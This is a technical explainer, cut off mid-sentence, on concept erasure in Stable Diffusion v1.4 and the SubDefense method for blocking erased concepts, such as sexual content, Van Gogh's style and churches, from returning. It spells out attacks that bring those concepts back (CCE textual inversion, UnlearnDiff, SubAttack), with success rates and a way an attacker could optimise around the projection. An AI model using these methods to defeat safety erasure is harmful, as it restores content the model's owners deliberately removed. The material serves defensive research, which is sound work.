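# Defending concept-erased diffusion models by constraining the text-embedding subspace

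## Why an erased concept can return through a new token

A text-to-image diffusion model generates pictures from written descriptions. Developers train these models on very large collections of images from the internet, so the models also learn to produce material that their owners or the law would keep out, such as copyrighted characters, real people's faces, a particular artist's style and sexual images. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. After erasure, typing the concept's name often fails to produce it. But an attacker who can give the model a vector of numbers directly, in place of a word's vector, can often find one that brings the concept back, even though no word in the vocabulary corresponds to it. One group of defences identifies the directions that such vectors rely on and removes, blocks or remaps them.

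Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model from 2022. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) benchmarked twelve published erasure methods in *eval-unlearn*, eleven of them on that version.

### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a church at night". The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each number in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary item. This vector is the *token embedding*, and in Stable Diffusion v1.4 it has 768 entries. At this stage, "church" has the same vector in every prompt.

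A transformer, a network that passes information between positions, then turns the sequence of vectors into a new sequence with one vector per position. The tokenizer, table and transformer together make up the text encoder, and its output for the whole prompt is the *text embedding*. According to its Hugging Face model card, Stable Diffusion v1-4 uses a fixed, pretrained text encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that matches images with captions.

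The picture itself starts as random noise. In the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced, the noise fills a compressed "latent" version of the image. A denoising network, called a U-Net after its shape, predicts the noise in the latent at each step, the sampler takes some of it away, and after the last step a decoder turns the clean latent into a picture. In training, the network learns to minimise

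$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the training procedure added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the text embedding and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction.

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer holds three learned matrices and computes

$$Q=W_Q h_t,\quad K=W_K c,\quad V=W_V c,\qquad \text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V,$$

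with $h_t$ for the layer's current image features and $m$ for the length of a key vector. The layer compares the query of every image location with the key of every token, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights. Each location then receives the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. So the keys settle which token counts where, and the values settle what it contributes. That division of labour is why Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, edit the values when they want to take a concept out. The *value space* is the space in which these vectors lie.

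One more step matters for erasure. At generation time the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon_{\varnothing}+s\,(\epsilon_{c}-\epsilon_{\varnothing}),\qquad s\ge 1.$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture, and $s$ sets how hard.

A defence can act on this route in four places. It can change vectors in the token-embedding table before the transformer processes them. It can change the text embedding, either by editing the encoder's output or by retraining the encoder. It can edit the keys and values in cross-attention, or the matrices that compute them. It can also retrain the whole denoising network. A constraint later in the route also applies to whatever enters earlier. If a defender cleans the table and an attacker then adds their own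 vector beside it, the cleaning has no effect on that vector, but the vector still has to pass through the transformer and every cross-attention layer.

### What erasure changes, and what it leaves

*TEA* (2026), which proposes a method for retraining the text encoder, formally defines erasure as turning a model $M$ into a model $M'$ for which inputs that carry the concept no longer lead to images that show it, while $M'$ behaves as $M$ did on unrelated inputs. Whether a model meets this definition depends on what counts as an input. If only sentences count, a model can satisfy the definition and still generate images of the concept when given a vector that no sentence produces.

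Filtering a model's outputs or its training images is simpler than erasing a concept, but both methods have known weaknesses. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) point out in *SuMa* that users can easily bypass an output filter once the model is public. They add that Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered the training images, made poorer pictures than its predecessor and still produced some explicit content.

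Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the erasure methods into three families: fine-tuning, closed-form edits of the weights, and interventions during generation that leave the weights alone. Four methods from the first two families recur as the erased models that others attack and defend:

- ESD fine-tunes the U-Net so that its noise prediction for the concept moves away from the original one, by reversing the direction of guidance.
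- UCE calculates new cross-attention weights in a single step from a closed formula.
- FMN fine-tunes the U-Net with a loss that steers attention away from the concept.
- SPM attaches small adapters to the layers of the U-Net and trains only those, with a penalty for disturbing nearby concepts.

All four change the image network and leave the text encoder as it was, which is the usual practice. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes work on the denoising network as the main line of research and work on the encoder as the exception. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked models from nine erasure methods in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, the paper behind the defence SubDefense, and all of those models shared one CLIP encoder.

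After such an erasure, the prompt "a photo of a church" therefore has the same text embedding as before. Only the network's response to that embedding and similar ones has changed. Other inputs may still produce the same picture, and some of them are ordinary prompts rather than attacks. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Starry Night" to models that no longer responded to "Van Gogh", and the pictures were still in his style.

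Some methods change the text encoder itself, but their edits also affect other concepts. An earlier method called Diff-QuickFix rewrites a single matrix in the transformer's first block, which seems to hold most of the information about visual attributes. In a test on sexual content by Lee and colleagues, it cut the share of offending images from 24.81% to 7.09%, but it also weakened the match between ordinary captions and their images, lowering the CLIP score from 0.310 to 0.273. They explain that the early layers hold something like a bag of shared features, which later layers assemble into whole concepts, so damaging a shared feature affects every concept built on it. They therefore train only the first block but measure the error at the last one. *TEA* lists other drawbacks of retraining the encoder, including the need for large training sets and compute-heavy rounds of training against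 attack prompts.

### Textual inversion

The technique that reopens erased models began as a convenience. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, wanted users to be able to put their own cat or favourite toy into generated pictures. A user supplies three to five photographs. The method adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and gives it a new token embedding $v$, which it adjusts until prompts that contain the placeholder reproduce the photographs:

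$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\rVert_2^2\right].$$

This is the training loss from above, except that the encoder and the denoising network stay frozen and only $v$ changes. Afterwards the placeholder works like any other word, so the user can ask for the cat on a beach or in an oil painting.

A single learned vector can capture details of an object that a written caption misses. Gal and colleagues paid annotators to describe objects so that an artist could recreate them, in both short captions and long ones of up to 30 words. The captions described an object's most prominent features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. The learned embedding captured both. Their experiments used an earlier latent diffusion model with a different text encoder, but the method also works with Stable Diffusion, because every such text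 encoder begins with a table of vectors.

Textual inversion leaves the weights unchanged and searches for an input that makes the network produce the right picture. If the search succeeds for "church" on a model from which churches were supposedly erased, the network can still draw them.

Recovering an erased concept through a new token shows that the model can compose the picture, but leaves open whether it still stored the concept. Textual inversion also works for a private cat that appeared in no training set. Nguyen and colleagues lean towards composition, suggesting that textual inversion gathers what the model retains about closely related concepts and rebuilds the target from it. The difference matters to a defender because leftovers of a concept can in principle be removed without much loss, whereas the parts from which a network could rebuild a church (towers, arches, stained glass)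 are also needed for other pictures.

### Existing tokens and free vectors

Studies of erased models mostly use two attacks, and both assume the attacker has the model's weights. UnlearnDiff searches for combinations of existing tokens to add to the prompt. With $N$ vocabulary items and $k$ added tokens, it has a finite set of $N^k$ combinations, all made of vectors from the embedding table, which the defender knows in advance. CCE, named after the paper "Circumventing Concept Erasure", applies textual inversion to the erased model and puts the resulting token in place of the concept's name. That token's embedding can be any point in the 768-dimensional space, including points outside the table.

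Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on the four base models, using 900 pairs of prompt and random seed per concept. The figures are the percentage of pairs for which a classifier detected the erased concept in the image.

| Erased model | Church, no attack | Church, UnlearnDiff | Church, CCE | Van Gogh, no attack | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff | Van Gogh, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 9.33 | 51.74 | 82.00 | 5.78 | 40.94 | 75.22 |
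| FMN | 51.56 | 35.33 | 97.78 | 21.56 | 100.00 | 93.33 |
| UCE | 6.55 | 61.67 | 81.89 | 71.44 | 100.00 | 95.67 |
| SPM | 43.78 | 53.67 | 76.67 | 43.78 | 53.49 | 81.67 |

With CCE, the concept came back in at least three quarters of the cases on every model. Even without an attack, FMN and SPM still produced churches about half the time when the prompt asked for one. UnlearnDiff's results were less consistent. On FMN it lowered the rate for churches, presumably because the added tokens moved the prompt away from the concept, and for Van Gogh it restored the concept more often than CCE on two of the four models.

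CCE is not the stronger attack in every cell of the table, even though it searches a larger space. UnlearnDiff takes longer to get its best results because it searches for a new combination for each pair of prompt and seed, which took about 15 minutes per pair. CCE learns one embedding per concept and uses it with all 900 pairs, so it averages about 11 seconds per pair.

CCE appears harder to stop than UnlearnDiff once a defender has trained the model against attacks. RACE and AdvUnlearn search for harmful token combinations of the UnlearnDiff kind and train the model to ignore them. Nguyen and colleagues tested both defenses on "garbage truck". UnlearnDiff succeeded in 19% of attempts against RACE and 18% against AdvUnlearn, while CCE succeeded in 68% against either, close to the 74% it reached on the original, unerased model. For Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff succeeded in 6% of attempts against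 RACE and 3% against AdvUnlearn, compared with 82% and 83% for CCE. Training against combinations of existing words covers only the embeddings those words can produce, and CCE's free vector can lie outside them. Training against learned embeddings did protect against UnlearnDiff, which succeeded in only 1.52% of cases on a model retrained against three of them.

### Taking directions out of a vector

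If a defender cannot list every harmful vector, they can try to list the directions that harmful vectors have in common. The tool for this is orthogonal projection. For a vector $z$ and a nonzero vector $v$ of the same length,

$$\operatorname{Proj}_{v}(z)=\frac{v\,v^\top}{\lVert v\rVert_2^2}\,z$$

is the part of $z$ that lies along $v$. For several directions, write them as the columns of a matrix $V$ with $d$ rows and $r$ linearly independent columns. The part of $z$ inside their span is

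$$\operatorname{Proj}_{V}(z)=V\,(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top z.$$

The middle factor corrects for overlap between the columns. If the columns are orthogonal and have unit length, this factor disappears and the formula becomes a sum of $r$ projections, one onto each column.

The defence keeps the remainder, $z'=z-\operatorname{Proj}_{V}(z)$. Multiplying by $V^\top$ gives $V^\top z'=V^\top z-V^\top z=0$, so the remainder is at right angles to every removed direction. A harmful vector wholly inside the span becomes zero, and any other vector loses only its component in the span. For instance, removing the first axis from $(3,4,12)$ leaves $(0,4,12)$ and reduces the squared length from 169 to 160. The number $r$ is the *rank of the defence*.

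How much does this cost a vector that has nothing to do with the concept? Write $P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. This matrix is symmetric and satisfies $P^2=P$, so the squared length of the removed part is $\lVert Pz\rVert_2^2=z^\top P z$. If $z$ has a fixed length and a uniformly random direction, then $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]=\frac{\lVert z\rVert_2^2}{d}I$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pz\rVert_2^2=\frac{\lVert z\rVert_2^2}{d}\operatorname{tr}(P)=\frac{r}{d}\,\lVert z\rVert_2^2,$$

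because $\operatorname{tr}(P)=\operatorname{tr}\big((V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top V\big)=r$. On average the projection takes away the fraction $r/d$ of the squared length. With $d=768$, a defence of rank 20 removes 2.6% and one of rank 100 removes 13.0%, which shortens the vector by about 7%. These are the two ranks in the main tests of SubDefense.

The calculation explains why a defender can remove quite a few directions without much harm to other words, but it makes the method look better than it is because word vectors are not random. Directions that encode "church" probably also help encode "chapel" and "cathedral", so those words will lose far more than the average. After the defender removes 100 directions, 668 dimensions remain, and an attacker's new search may use all of them. Whether the concept can return depends on how much of it lies in directions the defender failed to find.

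Where the projection happens also matters. The transformer is nonlinear, so removing a direction from the token embeddings is different from removing one from the text embedding, and a subspace found in one has no exact counterpart in the other.

### How researchers measure success and damage

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked generations in which a classifier finds the erased concept:

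$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{images in which the classifier finds the concept}}{\text{all images from the attack}}.$$

Lower scores are better for the defender. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use a standard object classifier for churches, a specialised nudity detector for sexual content and a classifier of painting styles for Van Gogh. They acknowledge that all three make mistakes, and each also involves a choice about what counts as a success. In the style test, an image counts if Van Gogh is among the classifier's three most likely artists, so a picture that merely resembles his work can count. This may partly explain why UCE scores 71.44% for Van Gogh without any attack.

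ASRs from different studies also can't be compared directly. Nguyen and colleagues use a different style classifier, generate 200 images per learned token from one fixed sentence, and count an attack as defeated if its ASR is below 20%. A low ASR also shows resistance only to the attacks that were tested. The benchmark by Mansi and colleagues includes three adversarial attacks, all of which search for prompts rather than learn a new embedding, so a high rank on it is little evidence of resistance to CCE.

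Two other numbers track what the defence does to harmless pictures. Researchers take thousands of captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and generate an image for each. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares these images as a group with a set of real photographs. An image-recognition network converts every image into a feature vector, and with $\mu_1,\Sigma_1$ and $\mu_2,\Sigma_2$ for the mean and covariance of the two sets of features,

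$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower is better. Nguyen and colleagues measured 17.04 for the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 26.25 after RACE had erased "garbage truck". The *CLIP score* is computed for each image as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and its caption, then averaged over all captions. Higher is better. Some papers multiply the score by 100, so 0.30 and 30 are the same result.

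Both are averages over ordinary scenes, so they hide the damage that erasure is most likely to do. According to Saha and colleagues, methods that harden a model against attacks often suppress neighbouring concepts too, so that erasing "garbage truck" also removes "tow truck". Few everyday captions mention a tow truck. If 50 captions in 10,000 name a close neighbour of the erased concept, and the CLIP score on those 50 falls from 30 to 20, the average falls by only 0.05, which nobody would notice in a table of results.

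## How SubDefense finds and removes the remaining directions

SubDefense edits an erased model's token embeddings to remove their components along a chosen set of directions. Chen and colleagues first posted the method in April 2025 and last revised the paper, *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, in October 2026. They assume that what an erased model retains of a concept lies, at least partly, along a limited number of directions in token-embedding space. A defender can then look for those directions as an attacker would and remove them from every token embedding.

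The paper uses the same search for attack and defense. The first five directions the search finds make up an attack called SubAttack, and SubDefense removes the first 100 (or 20, in one comparison).

The defence doesn't change the U-Net, so it can be applied after any erasure method that works on the U-Net. Most entries in siyich's collection *Unlearned (concept-erased) diffusion checkpoints*, which holds the erased models from the experiments, are a single file containing only the U-Net's weights. The token table belongs to the text encoder, so a developer can edit it without opening that file. But the search needs access to the whole model and a small set of pictures that show the concept.

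### Searching for one direction

The search is textual inversion on the erased model with a restriction on the answer. Let $v_1,\dots,v_N$ be the token embeddings of the vocabulary, of which there are more than 40,000. Ordinary textual inversion may return any point in the 768-dimensional space. Here the answer has to be a mixture of existing embeddings, with no negative amounts:

$$u=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0.$$

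The search adjusts the coefficients $\alpha_i$ until prompts containing $u$ lead the erased network to reproduce the pictures of, say, churches:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}\Big(z_t,t,c\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i v_i\Big)\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2\right].$$

This is the loss from the section on textual inversion, with $\theta'$ for the weights of the erased model, which stay frozen.

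The coefficients give the amount of each word in the combination, such as "abbey" or "kirk". They can't be negative, which keeps the combination readable, since it's hard to say what "abbey minus bicycle" would mean. This also limits the search to a cone. If negative coefficients were allowed, the search could reach practically any point that CCE can, because tens of thousands of vectors in 768 dimensions almost certainly span the whole space.

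The restricted search still finds the concept. On ESD, SubAttack brought back churches in 91.33% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 81.00%, compared with 82.00% and 75.22% for CCE. The comparison favors SubAttack, because Chen and colleagues count a success if any of its five embeddings works, while CCE has only one. In a separate test on sexual content, one direction succeeded in 61.7% of cases and the best of five in 78.0%, so the extra tries could account for SubAttack's whole lead.

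The search's success rate varies with the concept and the erasure method. For "garbage truck", SubAttack succeeded in 91.67% of cases on FMN and 77.67% on SPM, but only 44% on UCE and 31.33% on ESD. It recovered churches 31.67% of the time on a model erased with EraseDiff. A low rate could mean that little of the concept is left or that the search missed it. The difference matters to a defender because SubDefense removes only what the search has found.

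### Deflation

One direction is rarely enough. If the defender deleted $u_1$ and stopped, an attacker could use another mixture that has little in common with it. But simply running the search again might return $u_1$, or something close to it, since that was already a good answer. Chen and colleagues therefore take $u_1$ out of the whole vocabulary before they search again:

$$v_i^{(2)}=v_i-\frac{u_1^\top v_i}{\lVert u_1\rVert_2^2}\,u_1\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

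This step is called deflation. The next search mixes the deflated vectors $v_i^{(2)}$ instead of the original ones and returns $u_2$. The defender deflates the vocabulary again along $u_2$ and repeats the process until there are $r$ directions.

All of these directions are at right angles to each other, and no extra term in the loss is needed to make them so. After the first deflation $u_1^\top v_i^{(2)}=0$ for every token, and therefore

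$$u_1^\top u_2=\sum_i\beta_i\,u_1^\top v_i^{(2)}=0,$$

whatever coefficients $\beta_i$ the second search chooses. Later deflations subtract only vectors that are already perpendicular to $u_1$, so they can't bring it back. The same argument holds for every earlier direction. A hundred searches thus yield exactly 100 independent directions, provided that none of them returns zero.

Deflation means the searches must run one after another, because each search uses the vocabulary as modified by the previous one. Chen and colleagues report an average of about 20 minutes per learned embedding. At that rate, a rank-20 defence takes about seven hours and a rank-100 defence about 33 hours. The defender does this once for each combination of concept and erased model, without retraining the model.

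### Removing the span from the vocabulary

The last step goes back to the original vocabulary. With the learned directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, every token embedding becomes

$$v_i'=v_i-\operatorname{Proj}_V(v_i)=v_i-\sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{u_k^\top v_i}{\lVert u_k\rVert_2^2}\,u_k .$$

The projection simplifies to the sum on the right because the directions are orthogonal. Applying it to the whole table takes one matrix multiplication. The new table has the same size and format as the old one, so generation is no slower.

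For example, suppose that token embeddings had three entries instead of 768, that the first search returned $u_1=(3,4,0)$, and that the vocabulary contained a token at $(7,1,0)$. The token's dot product with $u_1$ is 25, which is also the squared length of $u_1$, so its component along $u_1$ is $(3,4,0)$. Deflation subtracts this component and leaves $(4,-3,0)$. If the second search puts all its weight on this token, then $u_2=(4,-3,0)$, which is orthogonal to $u_1$ because $3\cdot4+4\cdot(-3)=0$.

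Now take another token, $(5,0,2)$, and remove both directions from it. Its dot product with $u_1$ is 15, so the part along $u_1$ is

$$\tfrac{15}{25}(3,4,0)=(1.8,\,2.4,\,0),$$

and the first projection leaves $(3.2,-2.4,2)$. The dot product of this remainder with $u_2$ is $12.8+7.2=20$, so the part along $u_2$ is

$$\tfrac{20}{25}(4,-3,0)=(3.2,\,-2.4,\,0),$$

and the second projection leaves $(0,0,2)$. The squared length has gone from 29 to 20 to 4. Taking $u_2$ out first gives the same result.

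Without deflation, this procedure would not fully remove the subspace. For example, the vectors $(3,4,0)$ and $(7,1,0)$ span a plane but are not orthogonal. Subtracting the projection onto each from $(5,0,2)$ gives $(-1.7,-3.1,2)$, which still has a component in the plane because the part the two projections share is subtracted twice. The full projection formula corrects for this, but deflation makes the correction unnecessary.

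Deleting a direction does less harm than deleting the words in its recipe. Suppose $u$ is an equal mixture of $m$ words whose vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Projecting out $u$ then removes only $1/m$ of each word's squared length. Real word vectors overlap, so related words lose more, and the losses from a hundred directions add up. Still, this is why a defended model can paint a blue butterfly or a star-shaped lantern, as Chen and colleagues show, even when a recipe for Van Gogh draws heavily on "blue" and "star".

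### Existing tokens and new ones

After the edit, every vector in the table is perpendicular to all the removed directions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that UnlearnDiff minimises the same loss as CCE but then has to turn its result into real tokens, so it ends up with rows of the edited table. SubAttack mixes rows instead of choosing them, but mixing doesn't help it to get back into the removed span. With $P$ for the projection matrix,

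$$\sum_i\alpha_i(I-P)v_i=(I-P)\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,$$

so any mixture of cleaned vectors is itself clean. Both attacks can still succeed, but only with the part of the concept that lies outside the span.

CCE adds a row of its own. In the three-dimensional example every vocabulary vector now has the form $(0,0,z)$, yet nothing prevents an attacker from adding a token at $(3,4,2)$, which contains $u_1$ in full. The defender has to apply the same projection to the new vector when it enters the model,

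$$v_{\text{new}}'=v_{\text{new}}-\operatorname{Proj}_V(v_{\text{new}}),$$

which turns $(3,4,2)$ into $(0,0,2)$. Unlike the edit to the table, this is a step in the software, and the defender has to control that software. A company that runs the model on its own servers and lets customers upload learned tokens can project each upload. It has no such control over a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

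How good the defence looks in a test depends on when the attacker's search encounters this projection. Chen and colleagues ran CCE again from scratch on the defended model, and they apply the projection "no matter what" vector it has learned. They don't specify whether CCE optimised its vector through the projection or whether they projected the vector only once the search was over. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the attacker's loss, the two tests are

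$$\text{projected afterwards:}\quad v^*=\arg\min_v \mathcal{L}(v),\ \text{ then use } (I-P)v^*;$$

$$\text{optimised through it:}\quad v^*=\arg\min_v \mathcal{L}\big((I-P)v\big).$$

A search that ignores the projection and a search through it can give opposite results on the same model. In the example, the defence removes everything in the first two coordinates. If the network draws a church whenever any coordinate is large, a search that ignores the projection may find $(6,0,1)$. The projection reduces this to $(0,0,1)$, no church appears, and the defence seems to have worked. A search through the projection gains nothing from changing the first two coordinates, so it increases the third and finds $(0,0,6)$, which still produces a church after projection.

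If Chen and colleagues applied the projection only after running CCE, their ASR is a lower bound on what an attacker who knows about the defence could achieve. If CCE worked through the projection, the ASR is a fair measure of how much of the concept CCE can still reach in the remaining dimensions. Either way, rank 100 offers little protection, since CCE still recovered sexual content from the defended ESD model in 75.67% of cases, and a better-informed attacker is unlikely to do worse. The ambiguity matters more for the low rates reported at much higher ranks, which might partly reflect an attack optimised for a different model.

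### What the directions mean

Chen and colleagues call the directions interpretable because each is a weighted combination of vocabulary tokens. To interpret a whole set, they learn 100 directions per erased model, take each direction's 50 tokens with the largest coefficients, reduce them to word stems and find the most common stems.

For "church" on ESD and UCE, the common stems are religious names and places such as "mary", "abbey" and "rom", which the researchers read as Rome. They also found "kirk", the traditional word for a church in Scotland and northern England, and suggest that the model learned it in training and that erasure missed it. "Church" itself is prominent on FMN and SPM, the two models that still draw churches in over 40% of cases without any attack. For Van Gogh, all four models show explicit stems such as "vincent" and "gogh", alongside "monet", "munch", "artist", "nighter"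 and "oats". UCE shows the most explicit stems and also produces the concept most readily without an attack.

The pattern is plausible, and it suggests that where a method has worked well on an object, mostly the concept's neighbours remain. Some of the readings are loose, however. "Kirk" is also a surname and the name of a fictional starship captain, and Chen and colleagues explain "munch" partly by a joint exhibition of Munch and Van Gogh in Amsterdam.

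Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that the embeddings carry the concept and don't just happen to work on one network. They took embeddings learned on each erased model and used them in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 and in other erased models. The figures are the percentage of cases in which at least one of five embeddings produced the concept.

| Learned on | Used in | Van Gogh | Church |
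|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | original model | 86.00 | 87.22 |
| FMN | original model | 84.00 | 92.56 |
| UCE | original model | 88.44 | 85.56 |
| SPM | original model | 93.11 | 84.33 |
| ESD | UCE | 88.89 | 83.77 |
| UCE | ESD | 48.55 | 42.44 |
| UCE | FMN | 62.55 | 78.77 |

Embeddings learned on an erased model also produce the concept in the original model 84% to 98% of the time, including for sexual content. This fits the view that erasure left these associations in place rather than creating them. Transfer between erased models is less consistent. Embeddings from ESD work well in UCE, but those from UCE succeed in ESD 81.33% of the time for sexual content and less than half the time for Van Gogh and churches. A defender would therefore be unwise to reuse directions learned on a model erased with a different method.

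Transfer doesn't show that the recipes are interpretable, and three features of the method are reasons to be cautious about interpreting them. First, the search by default uses only the 5,000 tokens most similar to the concept, so the recipe for "church" was bound to include religious words. The differences between models are more informative, because all four share a text encoder and therefore have the same candidate tokens.

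Each direction also combines a very large number of tokens. For the first direction on ESD, Chen and colleagues scaled the coefficients so that their squares add up to 1, then counted how many tokens it takes to reach 0.9. It took 668 tokens for Van Gogh and 547 for "church", which is under 2% of the full vocabulary but 13% and 11% of the 5,000 candidates. Other methods that break a concept down into words usually keep 20 to 50. For sexual content the first direction needed 1,455 tokens and the hundredth 2,062, and when Chen and colleagues kept only the few dozen largest coefficients, the concept did not fully return. The lists of stems, which are based on 50 tokens per direction, therefore show only a small part of what makes the embedding work.

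Nor is the recipe unique. In the first direction for "church", 885 tokens have a coefficient of at least 0.01, and for Van Gogh 1,023 do. More than 768 vectors in a 768-dimensional space are always linearly dependent, which means that some nonzero combination $\sum_i\delta_i v_i$ of these tokens equals zero. Adding a small multiple of $\delta$ to the coefficients changes the recipe, keeps every amount positive and leaves the embedding exactly as it was:

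$$\sum_i(\alpha_i+\eta\,\delta_i)v_i=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i .$$

Infinitely many such combinations exist, and the search returns one of them. Later directions are even harder to interpret because their coefficients apply to deflated vectors. In the fiftieth round, for example, the coefficient for "abbey" applies to what remains of that word's vector after 49 directions have been removed.

The projection uses only the vector $u$, so the defence works equally well whichever list of words comes with $u$.

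### Whether a second search finds the same directions

If the directions that remain for an erased concept formed one fixed subspace of about 100 dimensions, two independent searches should both find it. Chen and colleagues tested this with sexual content on ESD. They split 100 pictures in half in three different ways and ran the search three times on each half, with a different random seed each time. This gave 18 sets of 100 directions each.

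To compare two sets, scale the directions to unit length and write them as the columns of $U$ and $V$. The overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2}{r}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\lVert\operatorname{Proj}_V(u_k)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. It is the average share of a direction's squared length that lies inside the other subspace: 1 if the two subspaces coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces the expected value is $r/d=100/768\approx0.13$, by the calculation in the previous section.

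| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same pictures, different seeds | 0.320 |
| Different pictures, same seed | 0.312 |
| Different pictures, different seeds | 0.312 |
| Random subspaces (expected) | 0.130 |

The searches' results overlap far more than they would by chance, clearly so given standard deviations of about 0.004, but they differ over most of the space. An overlap of 0.31 is about what two searches would have if they shared exactly 23 directions and picked the other 77 at random. Changing the pictures had almost no effect beyond that of changing the seed, so using more pictures probably wouldn't make the results much more similar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the search finds a reproducible representation of the concept, but not the only one or a complete one.

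Even the reproducible part may not be specific to the concept. Every search here mixes vectors from the same vocabulary, and word vectors cluster, whereas random subspaces can point anywhere. Two searches for unrelated concepts might therefore also overlap by more than 0.13. Comparing the 18 sets with directions learned for "church" would show how much of the 0.31 is specific to the concept. The test also covers only one concept on one erased model, so the figure may differ for objects and styles.

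The sets are more alike in their effects, and they give access to the same concept about equally well. On 60 combinations of prompt and seed, the first direction alone succeeded in 61.7% of cases on average, the best of the first ten in 81.9% and the best of the first 30 in 88.7%, compared with 15.0% with no attack. The standard deviation between runs was 7.8 points with one direction, 8.9 with ten and 5.9 with 30.

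This makes defense harder, because the defender removes one set of directions and the attacker can find another. On average, a direction from an independent search has 31% of its squared length inside the removed subspace. The projection removes that part and leaves 69% of the squared length, or about 83% of the vector's length.

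## How well SubDefense holds against renewed attacks

To test whether the remaining part of such a vector can still bring a concept back, Chen and colleagues attacked a series of erased models, applied SubDefense, and attacked again with UnlearnDiff, CCE or their own SubAttack. They also gave some of the models ordinary prompts with no attack.

All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Other research groups developed the erasure methods and, according to siyich, the models too, so the defence had to work on models that its designers didn't train. The test set has 300 to 900 pairs of prompt and random seed per concept. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs for which the original model had drawn the concept, so the score without erasure would be 100%. Each prompt appears with at least ten seeds, so 900 pairs contain at most 90 different prompts, and the results are less certain than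 those from 900 independent trials.

The tests of SubDefense cover sexual content, Van Gogh and churches. SubDefense removes 100 directions by default and 20 in the comparison with RECE, a competing defence. SubAttack uses five embeddings both before and after the defence is applied.

### Four tests on one erased model

The widest range of attacks was on ESD with sexual content. The figures are success rates in percent, with 100 directions removed.

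| Attack | ESD | ESD with SubDefense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.11 | 0.00 |
| UnlearnDiff | 51.11 | 4.56 |
| SubAttack | 97.56 | 42.33 |
| CCE | 85.11 | 75.67 |

The defence stopped every ordinary prompt in this test and more than nine tenths of UnlearnDiff's successes. It stopped over half of SubAttack's. CCE lost only about one success in nine. (Elsewhere in the paper the rate for ESD without an attack is 18.78%, a difference of six images in 900.)

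The zero in the first row depends partly on which directions the search happened to find. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues learned three sets of 100 directions independently, applied each to ESD and ran the same 60 pairs of prompt and seed without an attack. The concept appeared in four, none and two of the images (6.67%, 0% and 3.33%), so different sets block ordinary prompts about equally well. They did not optimise a new attack against each set, so this test doesn't show how much the results vary under attack.

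UnlearnDiff's result depends much more on the choice of prompts. For sexual content, its developers took prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Chen and colleagues wrote their own prompts but also ran the attack on I2P prompts for four erased models, again with 100 directions removed.

| Erased model | No attack, before | No attack, after | UnlearnDiff, before | UnlearnDiff, after |
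|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.56 | 9.93 | 74.47 | 41.13 |
| FMN | 87.94 | 37.59 | 97.87 | 45.39 |
| UCE | 21.98 | 13.47 | 78.72 | 45.39 |
| SPM | 55.31 | 34.04 | 91.49 | 58.97 |

UnlearnDiff now succeeds against ESD in 41.13% of cases, nine times the rate in the first table, although the attack and the erased model are the same. All but one of the percentages correspond to a whole number of images out of 141. With 141 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

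One possible reason is that the prompts in the main test name the concept, and the defence removes much of the vector for that name. Other words can lead to the same picture, and the defence removes less from their vectors. The results without an attack fit this explanation, since the defence reduced them to zero on the main test's prompts but only to 9.93% on I2P. For this concept, the I2P figure is the better guide to how the defence holds against UnlearnDiff, because the attack was designed for that kind of prompt.

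### Why a free vector gets through

The three attacks differ in which vectors they can still use once the defence is in place. With $P$ for the projection onto the removed directions, the vectors available for one added token are

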